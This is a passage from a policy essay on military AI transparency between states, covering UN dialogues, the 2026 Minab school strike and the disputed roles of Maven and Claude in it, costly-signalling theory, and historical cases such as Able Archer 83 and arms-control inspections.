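The widest gap between the two scores is for supporting civilian research at home, which delegates found fairly acceptable but gave the second-lowest average for impact. Joint declarations have the widest gap in the other direction. They had the highest average for impact, but delegates found ten other options more acceptable. Puscas suggests that governments hesitated because a declaration is a political commitment. Talks between militaries, which commit participants only to talking, did well on both scores. National strategies were the most acceptable option, but delegates expected them to have less impact.

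Delegates were comfortable with publishing lessons from weapons testing (acceptability score 3.5) but less so with publishing an outline of how their country reviews weapons (3.0), even though the outline would have left out all sensitive information. A ministry can write about good testing in general terms, but to outline its reviews it has to describe what it actually does. Puscas also thinks states may be less inclined to share information about their own processes. Another possible reason is that weapons reviews were already disputed in the CCW talks.

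These differences are small, and Puscas's summary of the workshop does not give the number of respondents. If there were 20, ten of them choosing the next score down would produce a gap of half a point. The countries are also anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether the states with the most advanced weapons took part. Puscas warns that a larger group might have given different answers.

The options were also mild, as none would have required a state to disclose a weapon's failure rate, its training data or what it did in a war. The survey therefore shows that governments like the idea of modest openness, but it provides little evidence of whether they would disclose the information that worries their neighbours most.

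### What states offered at the UN

The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) summarizes states' views on the opportunities and challenges of military AI. A government could fully answer a request for such views without describing any of its own systems.

States were more specific at five regional meetings that year, which Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands organised before a summit on responsible military AI. According to Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, one country described a unit that checks whether its armed forces' use of AI complies with the laws of war, and another described a framework for judging how trustworthy defence AI is. Participants also presented examples of AI in use, such as "smart camps" for peacekeepers and uncrewed craft that guard underwater infrastructure. They saw value in sharing such examples as a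 confidence-building measure.

Each government chose its own examples, which were success stories, and the published summary does not name most of the countries behind them. A neighbouring country worried about attack drones would learn very little from a presentation on smart camps.

Most of the states consulted expected to buy military AI from abroad, and wanted more openness from the companies that sell it. Without that openness, they can share less with each other, because a country that does not know what data its drone was trained on cannot tell its neighbours, even if it wants to. Governments in several regions also feared that armed groups would get hold of the technology. This gives them a reason for secrecy unrelated to rival states, since armed groups can also read whatever a ministry publishes to reassure its neighbours.

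The UN held its first informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. UNODA opened them to companies and researchers as well as states. UNODA (2026) asked participants, among other questions, how differences in terminology hinder confidence building. According to NDTV, India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, argued that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines" and asked for fair access to AI for developing countries. His statement, like the Chinese papers for the CCW, was a position on what all states should do.

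Participants discussed a voluntary information exchange, but Klare names no government that offered to start one. South Korea's ambassador proposed that states spend the following months considering next steps. The United States did not attend, although it had joined the regional meeting for Europe and North America a year earlier. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), an analysis from a Geneva security institute, describes the exchanges as a possible start for a permanent forum, but says this will be difficult because the great powers are reluctant to develop norms together.

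### Six kinds of secret

The governments in the earlier cases have mostly withheld six kinds of information. The table gives the main argument for keeping each kind secret and something a government could release without revealing the secret.

| Information | Main argument for secrecy | What a government could still release |
|---|---|---|
| Performance limits | An enemy would exploit the weak points | Faults that engineers have fixed in every weapon |
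| Training data | They belong to suppliers, and an enemy could look for gaps | Who checks the data, and how often |
| Target criteria | An enemy would disguise its forces | How many people check a target, and how old the evidence may be |
| Rules of engagement | An enemy would stop just short of what triggers fire | Simple rules meant to reassure, such as never firing first |
| Approvals and waivers | A number could reveal a secret weapon | Yearly totals, published late |
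| Records of use in war | Operations and inquiries are still under way | A redacted report on each serious accident |

Governments have the strongest case for secrecy about performance limits. An enemy that knows the conditions in which a drone fails can wait for them, so armies also hide the conditions in which they test. Civilians who live where the drones fly have the best claim to know about such failures, but a government can hardly warn them without also telling the enemy.

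Türkiye has openly insisted that the CCW report should not require states to share training data. UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025* records concerns about confidentiality and about enemies tampering with data. These are good reasons to keep the data themselves closed. The commercial reasons for secrecy are weaker, because a large defence ministry can write disclosure terms into its contracts, although a small country buying a finished drone from abroad has much less bargaining power.

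Disclosing the features that targeting software looks for would help an enemy hide. The rules for checking the software's suggestions are less sensitive. If an army announced that it never strikes a building on the basis of pictures more than six months old, an enemy might learn roughly how long a new site could go unnoticed, but not which sites the army had found. Everyone else would know the rule and, after a mistaken strike, could ask whether the army had followed it.

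Rules of engagement set out when soldiers may open fire, and disclosing them can help an enemy. For example, a pilot who knew that a ship's guns would fire automatically at two kilometres could safely approach to three. Armed forces are more willing to discuss these rules in private than in public, as the survey's good scores for military talks suggest. A navy may want a rival's officers to know how close they can come to its uncrewed boats, so that they keep away, even if it doesn't tell its own public.

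The argument for secrecy is weakest for approvals and waivers. The Pentagon must report them to Congress but has given no reason for refusing to discuss them in public. The United States has too many weapons programmes for a yearly total to identify any of them, though elsewhere a total could expose a country's only secret project.

Records of how military AI is used in war are sensitive while the same units are still fighting. Officials also have a motive for secrecy that they rarely admit, which is to avoid the compensation claims or prosecutions that a published mistake can bring. This liability harms the government but gives the enemy no advantage in battle. It also grows with the seriousness of the mistake, so a ministry that accepted it as a reason to withhold records would be most secretive about its worst errors.

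Alliance rules can apply to any of the six. They limit, for example, what the Netherlands can publish about its weapons reviews. But a state can ask its ally for consent to publish what the rules cover, and publish the rest in the meantime.

Governments do not apply these arguments evenly. In the war with Iran, American officials talked readily about AI when it seemed to work. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven had identified top-priority targets and helped to choose the weapons to use against them. In June the administration admitted in a federal lawsuit that it had used Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company, to enable strikes on Iran. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) explains that the government made the admission to defend one of Musk's data centres. The government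 would hardly have named the software to help a company in court if doing so had endangered operations.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182.

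The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International study of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website.

American officials have said very little about the strike on the record. The military had evidence almost at once that it had hit the school, an official told the Associated Press (2026), but by July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. Almost everything known about AI's part comes from unnamed sources in the press:

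- In March The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data programs had caused the mistake. It added that Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.
- The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, blames a missed note from an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier, and computer systems that did not exchange information. It also says that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.
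- In July The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarised a CNN report that the military's target-development platform had contained alerts about old intelligence. Officials ignored repeated warnings to check it again, for the sake of "expediency".
- Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* takes its headline from its sources. It notes that reviewers who had only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military.
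- A Bloomberg investigation in September listed flawed intelligence, old satellite pictures, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises it under a headline that goes well beyond those findings.

Most of these accounts can be true at once. An old record may have shown the school as part of the base, the software may have passed it on as a target, and people may have approved it without checking it again. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) fits this explanation. It reports that Bloomberg found Maven had recommended the site, and that David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a human made the final decision. Under this explanation, Maven would have repeated an old human error, and the speed of the campaign would have left less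 time to catch it.

Accounts of Claude's role conflict. Outsiders cannot tell whether the model only marks points of interest or suggests 1,000 targets, which would give it a larger part in a strike.

The companies have not settled the question either. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei said in June, more than three months after the strike, that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, his company's model had played. A supplier that does not know whether its model was used cannot look for a fault in it, let alone correct one.

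### What the Pentagon had not published

On 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings. The public therefore had no official account of whether Maven had proposed the school, which AI models were involved, how old the intelligence was or who had dismissed the warnings.

The findings reached US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, in April. An official told CNN, in a report carried by the television station KEYT, that publication was delayed because investigators then had to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. This would be a fair reason for a delay of some months. But in October Bloomberg reported that the investigation had been all but finished for months. Advisers to Hegseth had reportedly told staff that it would not be made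 public until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest, a story summarised in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). If Bloomberg is right, the Pentagon withheld the report to protect the government in the elections rather than to protect US forces from Iran.

The Pentagon has published reports faster after other disasters. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and the Pentagon published a redacted report within seven weeks. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, the military published one in just under seven months, while the war there continued. Such reports give critics an official account to test, but they can still mislead. American officials admitted only years later that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters.

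### Rivals, parliaments and the public

Iran could learn something from the full Minab report, such as how long an American database can keep outdated information about a site. Since the two countries were still fighting in November, the Pentagon had good reason to black out such details. It had less reason to withhold everything, because Iran has known since February what the missiles hit and newspapers have described the main failures. A short official summary would add little that Iranian commanders could use.

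The risk of helping an enemy is an even weaker argument against telling Congress, because its committees can read secret reports in closed session. On 12 March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target. According to Air Force Times, 46 Democratic senators had sent a similar request a few days before. The Democrats had an obvious political interest in asking before an election, but the question was the right one. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still demanding the findings in July.

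A closed briefing would let Congress check the Pentagon's work, but members could not tell voters what they had learned. It also would not inform the families of the dead or allies. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, so its member countries have a practical interest in knowing whether the software or the people around it failed in Minab.

Publication also lets outsiders see whether a military has learned from its mistakes. Within two weeks of the strike, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for reform and accountability. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the result afterwards, not in whether a human or a machine decides. The Pentagon can check results in secret, but the staff cuts Bloomberg described reportedly hit the office for protecting civilians, so the public has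 some reason to doubt that the work is getting done.

AI's part in the war has become a diplomatic issue despite the Pentagon's silence. At the Security Council in the last week of November, Iran's ambassador to the UN accused the United States and Israel of using AI as "an instrument of aggression". The United States had published no findings on Minab that it could use to answer him.

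## Does transparency reduce suspicion or feed it?

An official report on Minab would have let the United States answer Iran's accusation at the UN, but Iranian officials might not have believed the report. Supporters of transparency assume that armed forces fear each other partly out of ignorance, so accurate information should calm them. Critics reply that many rivals have good reason to be afraid, and that information can confirm their fear, exaggerate it or help one side attack.

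### Signals that a hostile state would not send

In 1970 Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices as evidence of a state's intentions. A signal is a statement or gesture that an honest government and a dishonest one can make equally easily, such as a published policy on autonomous weapons. An index is behaviour that observers think a state could not easily fake. The number of drones that a neighbour counts at a border base is closer to an index.

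James Fearon argued in the 1990s that leaders can make a threat believable by tying their hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, or by sinking costs, which means spending money they will not get back. Andrew Kydd later applied similar reasoning to reassurance. A state that wants peace can show it by taking a step that an aggressor would find too risky. Mikhail Gorbachev took such a step in December 1988, when he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 and withdraw from Eastern Europe tanks and river-crossing units that it would have needed to invade West Germany.

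Such a step is a costly signal, meaning that a state with hostile intentions would have to give up a lot to copy it. A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes.

Suppose a country publishes a policy on its autonomous weapons. Before this, its neighbour thought there was a 40% chance that the country was restrained, meaning that it wanted them only for defence. The neighbour thinks that 80% of restrained states would publish such a policy, and that 70% of other states would too, to look good. Of 100 countries like this one, 40 would be restrained and 32 of those would publish, as would 42 of the other 60. So 32 of the 74 publishers would be restrained, and the neighbour's estimate rises from 40% to about 43%.

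Now suppose the country moves its armed drones far back from the border and lets the neighbour's officers count them there. The neighbour thinks that half of restrained states would do this, but only 10% of the others. That makes 20 restrained states and 6 others, so the neighbour's belief that the country is restrained rises to about 77%.

| | Restrained states that do it | Other states that do it | Belief if the country does it | Belief if it does not |
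|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy | 80% | 70% | 43% | 31% |
| Pull back the drones | 50% | 10% | 77% | 27% |

The last column shows why easy disclosures still matter. Publishing the policy raises the neighbour's belief by only three points, but refusing to publish lowers it by nine, because most states of either kind would have published. Foreign analysts may therefore have learned more from the Pentagon's refusal since 2023 to discuss its reviews than from the directive. A state's silence is much weaker evidence where hardly any state publishes.

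Each disclosure multiplies the odds that a state is restrained by the ratio of the two percentages. That ratio is 80 to 70, or about 1.14, for the policy and 5 for the withdrawal. Twelve disclosures like the policy would together raise the odds about as much as one withdrawal if they were independent, but they are not, because a government willing to fake one policy can fake twelve.

A costly signal also has less effect on a very suspicious rival. If the neighbour had started at 5%, the withdrawal would have raised its belief to only 21%. The percentages are the neighbour's guesses, which may be wrong. If the neighbour heard that the drones were obsolete, it might estimate that 45% of hostile states would have moved them too. The withdrawal would then raise its belief to 43%, no more than the published policy did.

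### Which disclosures about AI are costly

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The paper uses four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the sender incurs the cost.

| Kind | When the sender pays | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | Policy statements; public commitments to test AI models |
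| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Large investments in test facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once, but good conduct can win some of it back | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily |

A signal reassures only if it places a greater burden on a hostile state than on a restrained one. A test range for drones is expensive, but it also makes the drones work better, so an aggressive state would willingly build one. CSET's other examples have the same weakness to varying degrees. An army that could interpret its AI models better would make fewer mistakes, but it might also attack more effectively.

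Some disclosures would be harder for a hostile state to copy. If an army agreed in advance to share the flight record of any drone that crossed the border, a government that planned to pass off deliberate raids as malfunctions would lose its excuse, while an honest government would lose only some privacy about its drones. The United States would also give something up by writing Directive 3000.09 into law, since that would limit what a later administration could do, and it gave something up when the Pentagon's test office published annual reports that exposed American failures.

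Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are less hopeful about costly signals. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use extremely powerful AI to threaten their survival. Sunk costs would not work, they argue, because an aggressive America would gain even more than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm until it was ready, and so would accept the same costs. Promises would also be weak. American voters might not punish a president for breaking one made to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it, and a state that had become dominant would care less about its reputation abroad.

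Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs. The United States might, for example, place assets in escrow that it would lose if it broke its commitment. No state has tried anything like this, and the assets would have to be worth more than what the United States could gain by attacking.

Their scenario is extreme, and they stress that such dominance may be impossible. Two hundred drones near a border do not give anyone world dominance, so there is a limit to what an aggressor would do to hide its plans for them. But one problem they raise also applies in less extreme cases. A signal shows what the current government wants, and governments change, as they did between the 2023 directive and the order to replace it. Patell and Guest suggest that regular diplomacy can help by renewing the assurance. A change of leaders can also be an opportunity. According to a summary on the New Books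 Network, Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) finds that political upheaval at home can make arms control between enemies possible.

AI also makes some acts harder to interpret. Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma* that general-purpose models make it easy to turn civilian AI to military use, so other states struggle to tell why a government is developing them. A defence ministry that buys a commercial language model may want it for personnel records or for choosing targets. The ministry could easily promise to use it only for personnel records, but other states would find that promise nearly impossible to check.

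### When openness backfires

Evidence of strength can frighten a rival into trying to catch up, even when nobody meant it as a military message. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo reached superhuman performance at the board game Go in public matches. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. A filmed trial of a drone swarm would alarm them more, even if an army released it to show how carefully it tests.

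The Federation of American Scientists' *The Limits of Transparency* quotes a warning by the political scientist Kristin Lord that better information about other states' forces may expose their vulnerability and encourage the strong to attack the weak. For example, a state may leave its neighbour alone because it overestimates the neighbour's drones. The neighbour would lose that protection if it published honest failure rates.

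A rival's hardliners can also quote whatever parts of a disclosure suit them. Bernard Finel and Lord studied this in a 1999 article on seven crises, from the War of 1812 to the Chinese-Soviet border dispute of 1969. They chose cases in which neither side wanted war, though four ended in war. According to the Wilson Quarterly's summary, *Too Much Information*, transparency often made the crisis worse, its effect on the First World War was unclear, and in one case a lack of transparency seemed to let tensions ease.

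Before the war of June 1967, Israel was much more open than Egypt, and the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could follow Israel's press and domestic arguments. The press stressed the most belligerent statements by Israeli leaders, but it also showed a public divided over how to respond. Nasser concluded that he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain. In Finel and Lord's view, he had so much information that he could find support for whatever he already believed.

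In 1898, Britain and France nearly fought over Fashoda, a post on the upper Nile. Both had a free press, and newspapers in each country played up the other's threats and played down its conciliatory remarks. The main policymakers managed to ignore much of this and kept negotiating in secret. The two countries avoided war only because France accepted a humiliating defeat. Finel and Lord think the crisis might have ended sooner or never begun without transparency.

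That last claim is hard to test, because we can't know how 1898 would have gone without newspapers. Seven crises are also too few to show how often openness does harm. And Finel and Lord mostly studied the noise of open politics, which differs from one government deliberately informing another, for example through a confidential launch notice that produces no headlines. Their cases are more relevant to the leaked American targeting doctrine, which the press in several countries exaggerated. The secret talks over Fashoda even support private disclosure, because the two governments learned more from each other in those talks than from the newspapers. Lord herself concludes that transparency is good for international politics on balance, partly because it makes governments more accountable.

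Finally, a rival may see a disclosure as a trick. In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to photograph each other's territory from the air. The Soviet Union rejected it as a plan for espionage. That suspicion had some basis, because at least one American general expected the flights to help the United States more. The same suspicion was one reason to stay away from the Zapad 2025 exercise, where Belarus chose what the observers saw.

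### What international bodies achieved

In *Promoting Peace with Information*, Lindley (2006) tested both views by studying deliberate exchanges of information in four UN peacekeeping missions and in five crises handled by the Concert of Europe, the system of great-power meetings that began after Napoleon's defeat.

The first crisis began in late 1814, when Russia occupied Poland and Prussia claimed Saxony. On 3 January 1815 Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty against them. The British foreign minister told the Tsar about it the next day. Russia then made Prussia back down, and the crisis soon ended. The news worked because it showed Russia and Prussia how strong the opposition was, although it calmed nobody.

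Lindley found that transparency helped to end two of the Concert's crises peacefully and led to peaceful standoffs in two others, though it sometimes raised the risk of war in the process. Transparency can therefore prevent a war without reducing suspicion. For example, a state that demonstrates its air defences against drones may deter an attack but leave its neighbour as suspicious as before.

The UN missions had mixed results. In Cambodia, some voters feared that the pencils at polling stations contained radio beacons that would reveal their choices to satellites. UN radio explained how the ballot worked, and about 90% of voters turned out. A similar campaign in Namibia preceded a turnout of 96%. In Cyprus, the rules let each side repair its fortifications but not strengthen them, and peacekeepers reported which it was doing. But the two sides were sometimes so suspicious that no report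 could reassure them. On the Golan Heights, Israel and Syria already knew so much about each other that UN inspectors could add little.

From these cases Lindley concludes that transparency works best where people have little information, where their biases are not too strong to shift, and where the body providing the information has enough resources and power. Military AI meets the first condition, because satellites show little of what software does, but biases are often too strong to shift. In addition, the Cambodian voters heard from the UN, which was not a party to their conflict, while a ministry describing its own drones has an obvious interest in sounding harmless.

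Hungary and Romania are closer to the case of two suspicious armies. In March 1990 almost 20,000 ethnic Hungarians and Romanians clashed in Tirgu Mures, a town in Transylvania, a Romanian region that Hungary had once ruled. Romania proposed a bilateral Open Skies agreement that July. Once talks began, the two governments settled the main points in three days, and signed the treaty in May 1991. Each country could fly over the other four times a year with seven days' notice.

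The Hungarian negotiator claimed the flights had an enormous effect, and a Pentagon official responsible for the wider Open Skies treaty agreed that they had calmed tensions, though neither man was a neutral judge. Lindley thinks the appearance of openness mattered about as much as the photographs, which is plausible because four announced flights a year could not reveal much. Both governments also wanted good relations and foreign investment. Their flights show that openness can help two governments that already want to reduce tensions, which is easier than winning over a hostile one.

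### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staff officers rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. They exchanged messages between headquarters, and few troops moved. NATO held the exercise every year, and Soviet intelligence routinely watched it. But the 1983 version used new message formats and came at a bad time. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. Since 1981 the KGB had been collecting possible signs of a surprise nuclear attack.

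Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert during the exercise. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in charge of intelligence in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level in response. The Soviet alert ended after the exercise did.

Historians disagree about how alarmed the Soviet leaders were, and the evidence that they panicked is weaker than the evidence for the alert. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, described urgent messages from Moscow about a possible attack. In 1990 a US presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations on a "hair trigger". But an American intelligence estimate of May 1984 had found that Soviet leaders did not believe war was imminent, and the historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that the war scare was largely a myth. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev,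 one of the most senior Soviet officers in 1983, later said that he did not remember the exercise.

If Soviet leaders really were alarmed, a notice that Able Archer was an exercise might have done little to reassure them. Soviet planners thought an exercise would be good cover for an attack, and an attacker would have sent the same notice. With an end date, they could at least have checked whether the exercise finished on time.

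If the sceptics are right, the Soviet Union stayed fairly calm because its intelligence officers had watched similar exercises for years. That would be a reason to announce drone exercises routinely, long before a crisis, since a neighbour that has often seen swarms take off and land on schedule has less reason to fear the next one. The army should also explain visible changes. NATO could have told Moscow that it was introducing new message formats without revealing what the messages said.

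### When monitoring exposes too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why two states may fail to agree on inspections even when both would gain from limiting their weapons. In their model, one state could build a new weapon and the other wants to stop it. The game runs in many short periods:

1. The inspecting state either offers a settlement of their dispute or takes costly action, such as attacking or building up its own forces.
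2. The arming state decides whether to let inspectors in and whether to accept the offer.
3. It then decides whether to try secretly to build the weapon. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*.
4. If the attempt fails, the other state detects it with probability *τ*, which is higher if inspectors are present. If the attempt succeeds, everyone learns of the weapon.
5. If the inspecting state discovers cheating, it ends the deal and the arming state loses the benefits.

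The arming state will keep its word only if it expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain:

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

*S* is the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict, and also the most the arming state can lose if it is caught. *G* is what that state would gain from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished. *δ* is slightly below 1 because states care a little less about the future than the present.

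In an invented example that leaves out *δ*, the two states have 100 points to divide. A conflict would leave the inspecting state with 60 points and the arming state with 30, and destroy the other 10. With the new weapon, the arming state could get 70. An attempt to build it uses up 1 point and has a 20% chance of success. Cheating therefore brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 40 − 1 = 7 points, while a state that is caught loses 10. The arming state complies if 10 × (0.2 + 0.8*τ*) is at least 7, so inspectors must be able to detect at least about 63% of failed attempts. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

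Inspectors also see things that would help in a war, which creates a second requirement, for security. The arming state can always expel them and try to build the weapon, which is worth 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 30 − 1 = 37 points. It will accept no less than that, which leaves at most 63 for the inspecting state. If the inspections raise the value of an attack from 60 points to 62, a deal is still possible. If they raise it to 66, the inspecting state would rather attack than accept 63. No division of the 100 points can then satisfy both states, although both would be better off without the conflict.

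Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three historical periods, including the years after the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq blocked inspections mainly at sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took its obstruction, which was meant to protect Saddam, as proof that it was hiding weapons. This fed the suspicion that led to the invasion of 2003.

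Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could watch under construction for years, but not armies or aircraft, whose limits would have required inspections. British ministers feared that inspectors would find their military stores nearly empty, and that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles succeeded because negotiators made the inspections less revealing. The United States had first proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept this at its own sites. The final treaty relied on narrower inspections, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without exposing the details of permitted ones.

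### Applying the model to software

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be severe when a capability is small, resembles civilian products and can appear quickly at many sites. Targeting software has all three features, so it is close to the worst case in their model.

| What states might limit | Can rivals check without inspectors? | What else would inspectors learn? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
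| Battleships, 1920s | Yes | No inspections needed | Agreement |
| Armies and aircraft between the wars | No | Empty stores and weak defences | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | No | Fairly little, after changes to the inspections | Agreement |
| Software that lets drones pick targets | No | How the drones find targets and how to fool them | Probably no agreement |

An inspector who read a drone's code could learn which camouflage defeats it, and a copy of the software would give the rival the capability itself. A less revealing inspection might miss a hidden autonomous mode. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) adds that states do not want arms control to restrict valuable civilian technology. A limit on all software that recognises vehicles from the air, for example, would also cover traffic monitoring.

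The problem is worse when a state can improve its weapons quickly. In the example above, raising the chance of success from 20% to 50% would make cheating worth 19 points, so a penalty of 10 could not deter it even if detection were certain. This doesn't arise in the model because each period is assumed to be short enough for the inspecting state to react before the other has got far. Reports every few months were enough for battleships, which took years to build, but a drone update can take a night, so inspectors would have to watch almost continuously.

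The model's conclusions may even be too optimistic for software, because they rest on the assumption that a state with a new weapon will reveal it to bargain from strength. A state might reveal a nuclear bomb for that reason, but it could prefer to keep an autonomous mode secret until a war so that the other side doesn't prepare defences against it.

However, Coe and Vaynman are explaining limits on weapons, which require confidence that the other side complies. Most of the AI measures that armed forces have discussed do not limit weapons. An army that names the officials who approve its drones is not asking its neighbour to disarm in return, so the disclosure is worthwhile even if it improves understanding only modestly. It still must not help an enemy much.

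Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could reduce the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied. For example, a neutral laboratory might test a drone and announce only whether it stopped when ordered. But states might not trust the laboratory, because inspection teams in Iraq were infiltrated.

Iraq also shows that a country that turns away inspectors during a crisis looks guilty, even if it only wants to protect its defences. Armed forces could reduce this risk by stating in peacetime which information about AI they will not share with anyone, and why. A later refusal would then be less surprising.

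### What experiments can add

Experiments give similar people different information and compare their reactions, so unlike historical cases, they can show what a rival would have believed without a disclosure. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) tested the four kinds of signal that CSET later applied to AI. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which found that the prospect of public punishment for a broken promise can make an assurance credible.

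None of this work tests disclosures about military AI, so the percentages in the example of the published policy are guesses. The role-play between American and Chinese experts, in which nobody believed that a fatal malfunction was an accident, is more relevant, but it had no comparison group. A better test would give officers from several countries the same account of a drone that crossed a border and fired. Half would first read that the drone's owner had published its testing rules and reported earlier faults. Both groups would then estimate the chance that the incident was an accident, and the difference would show how much the disclosure affected their suspicion.

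### When openness calms a rival

Openness can reduce suspicion only if the suspicion is at least partly mistaken. A country whose drones are for defence can gain by showing where it keeps them and who controls them. If a country is preparing an attack, accurate information should alarm its neighbour and may give the neighbour time to prepare.

Even a true statement needs support from something the rival can check. For AI, that is usually how the army behaves rather than its software. Each time an army's drones keep to their announced area and end date, its next announcement becomes a little more believable, at least for that kind of exercise. A weapon's weak points are still better kept secret, particularly by the weaker side, as China argues.

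In a crisis, a private message to a rival's officers is less likely than a public statement to inflame newspapers and hardliners, as with the secret talks over Fashoda. Public statements are more useful in calmer times, when other governments can study them and a leader who later breaks a promise may face consequences.
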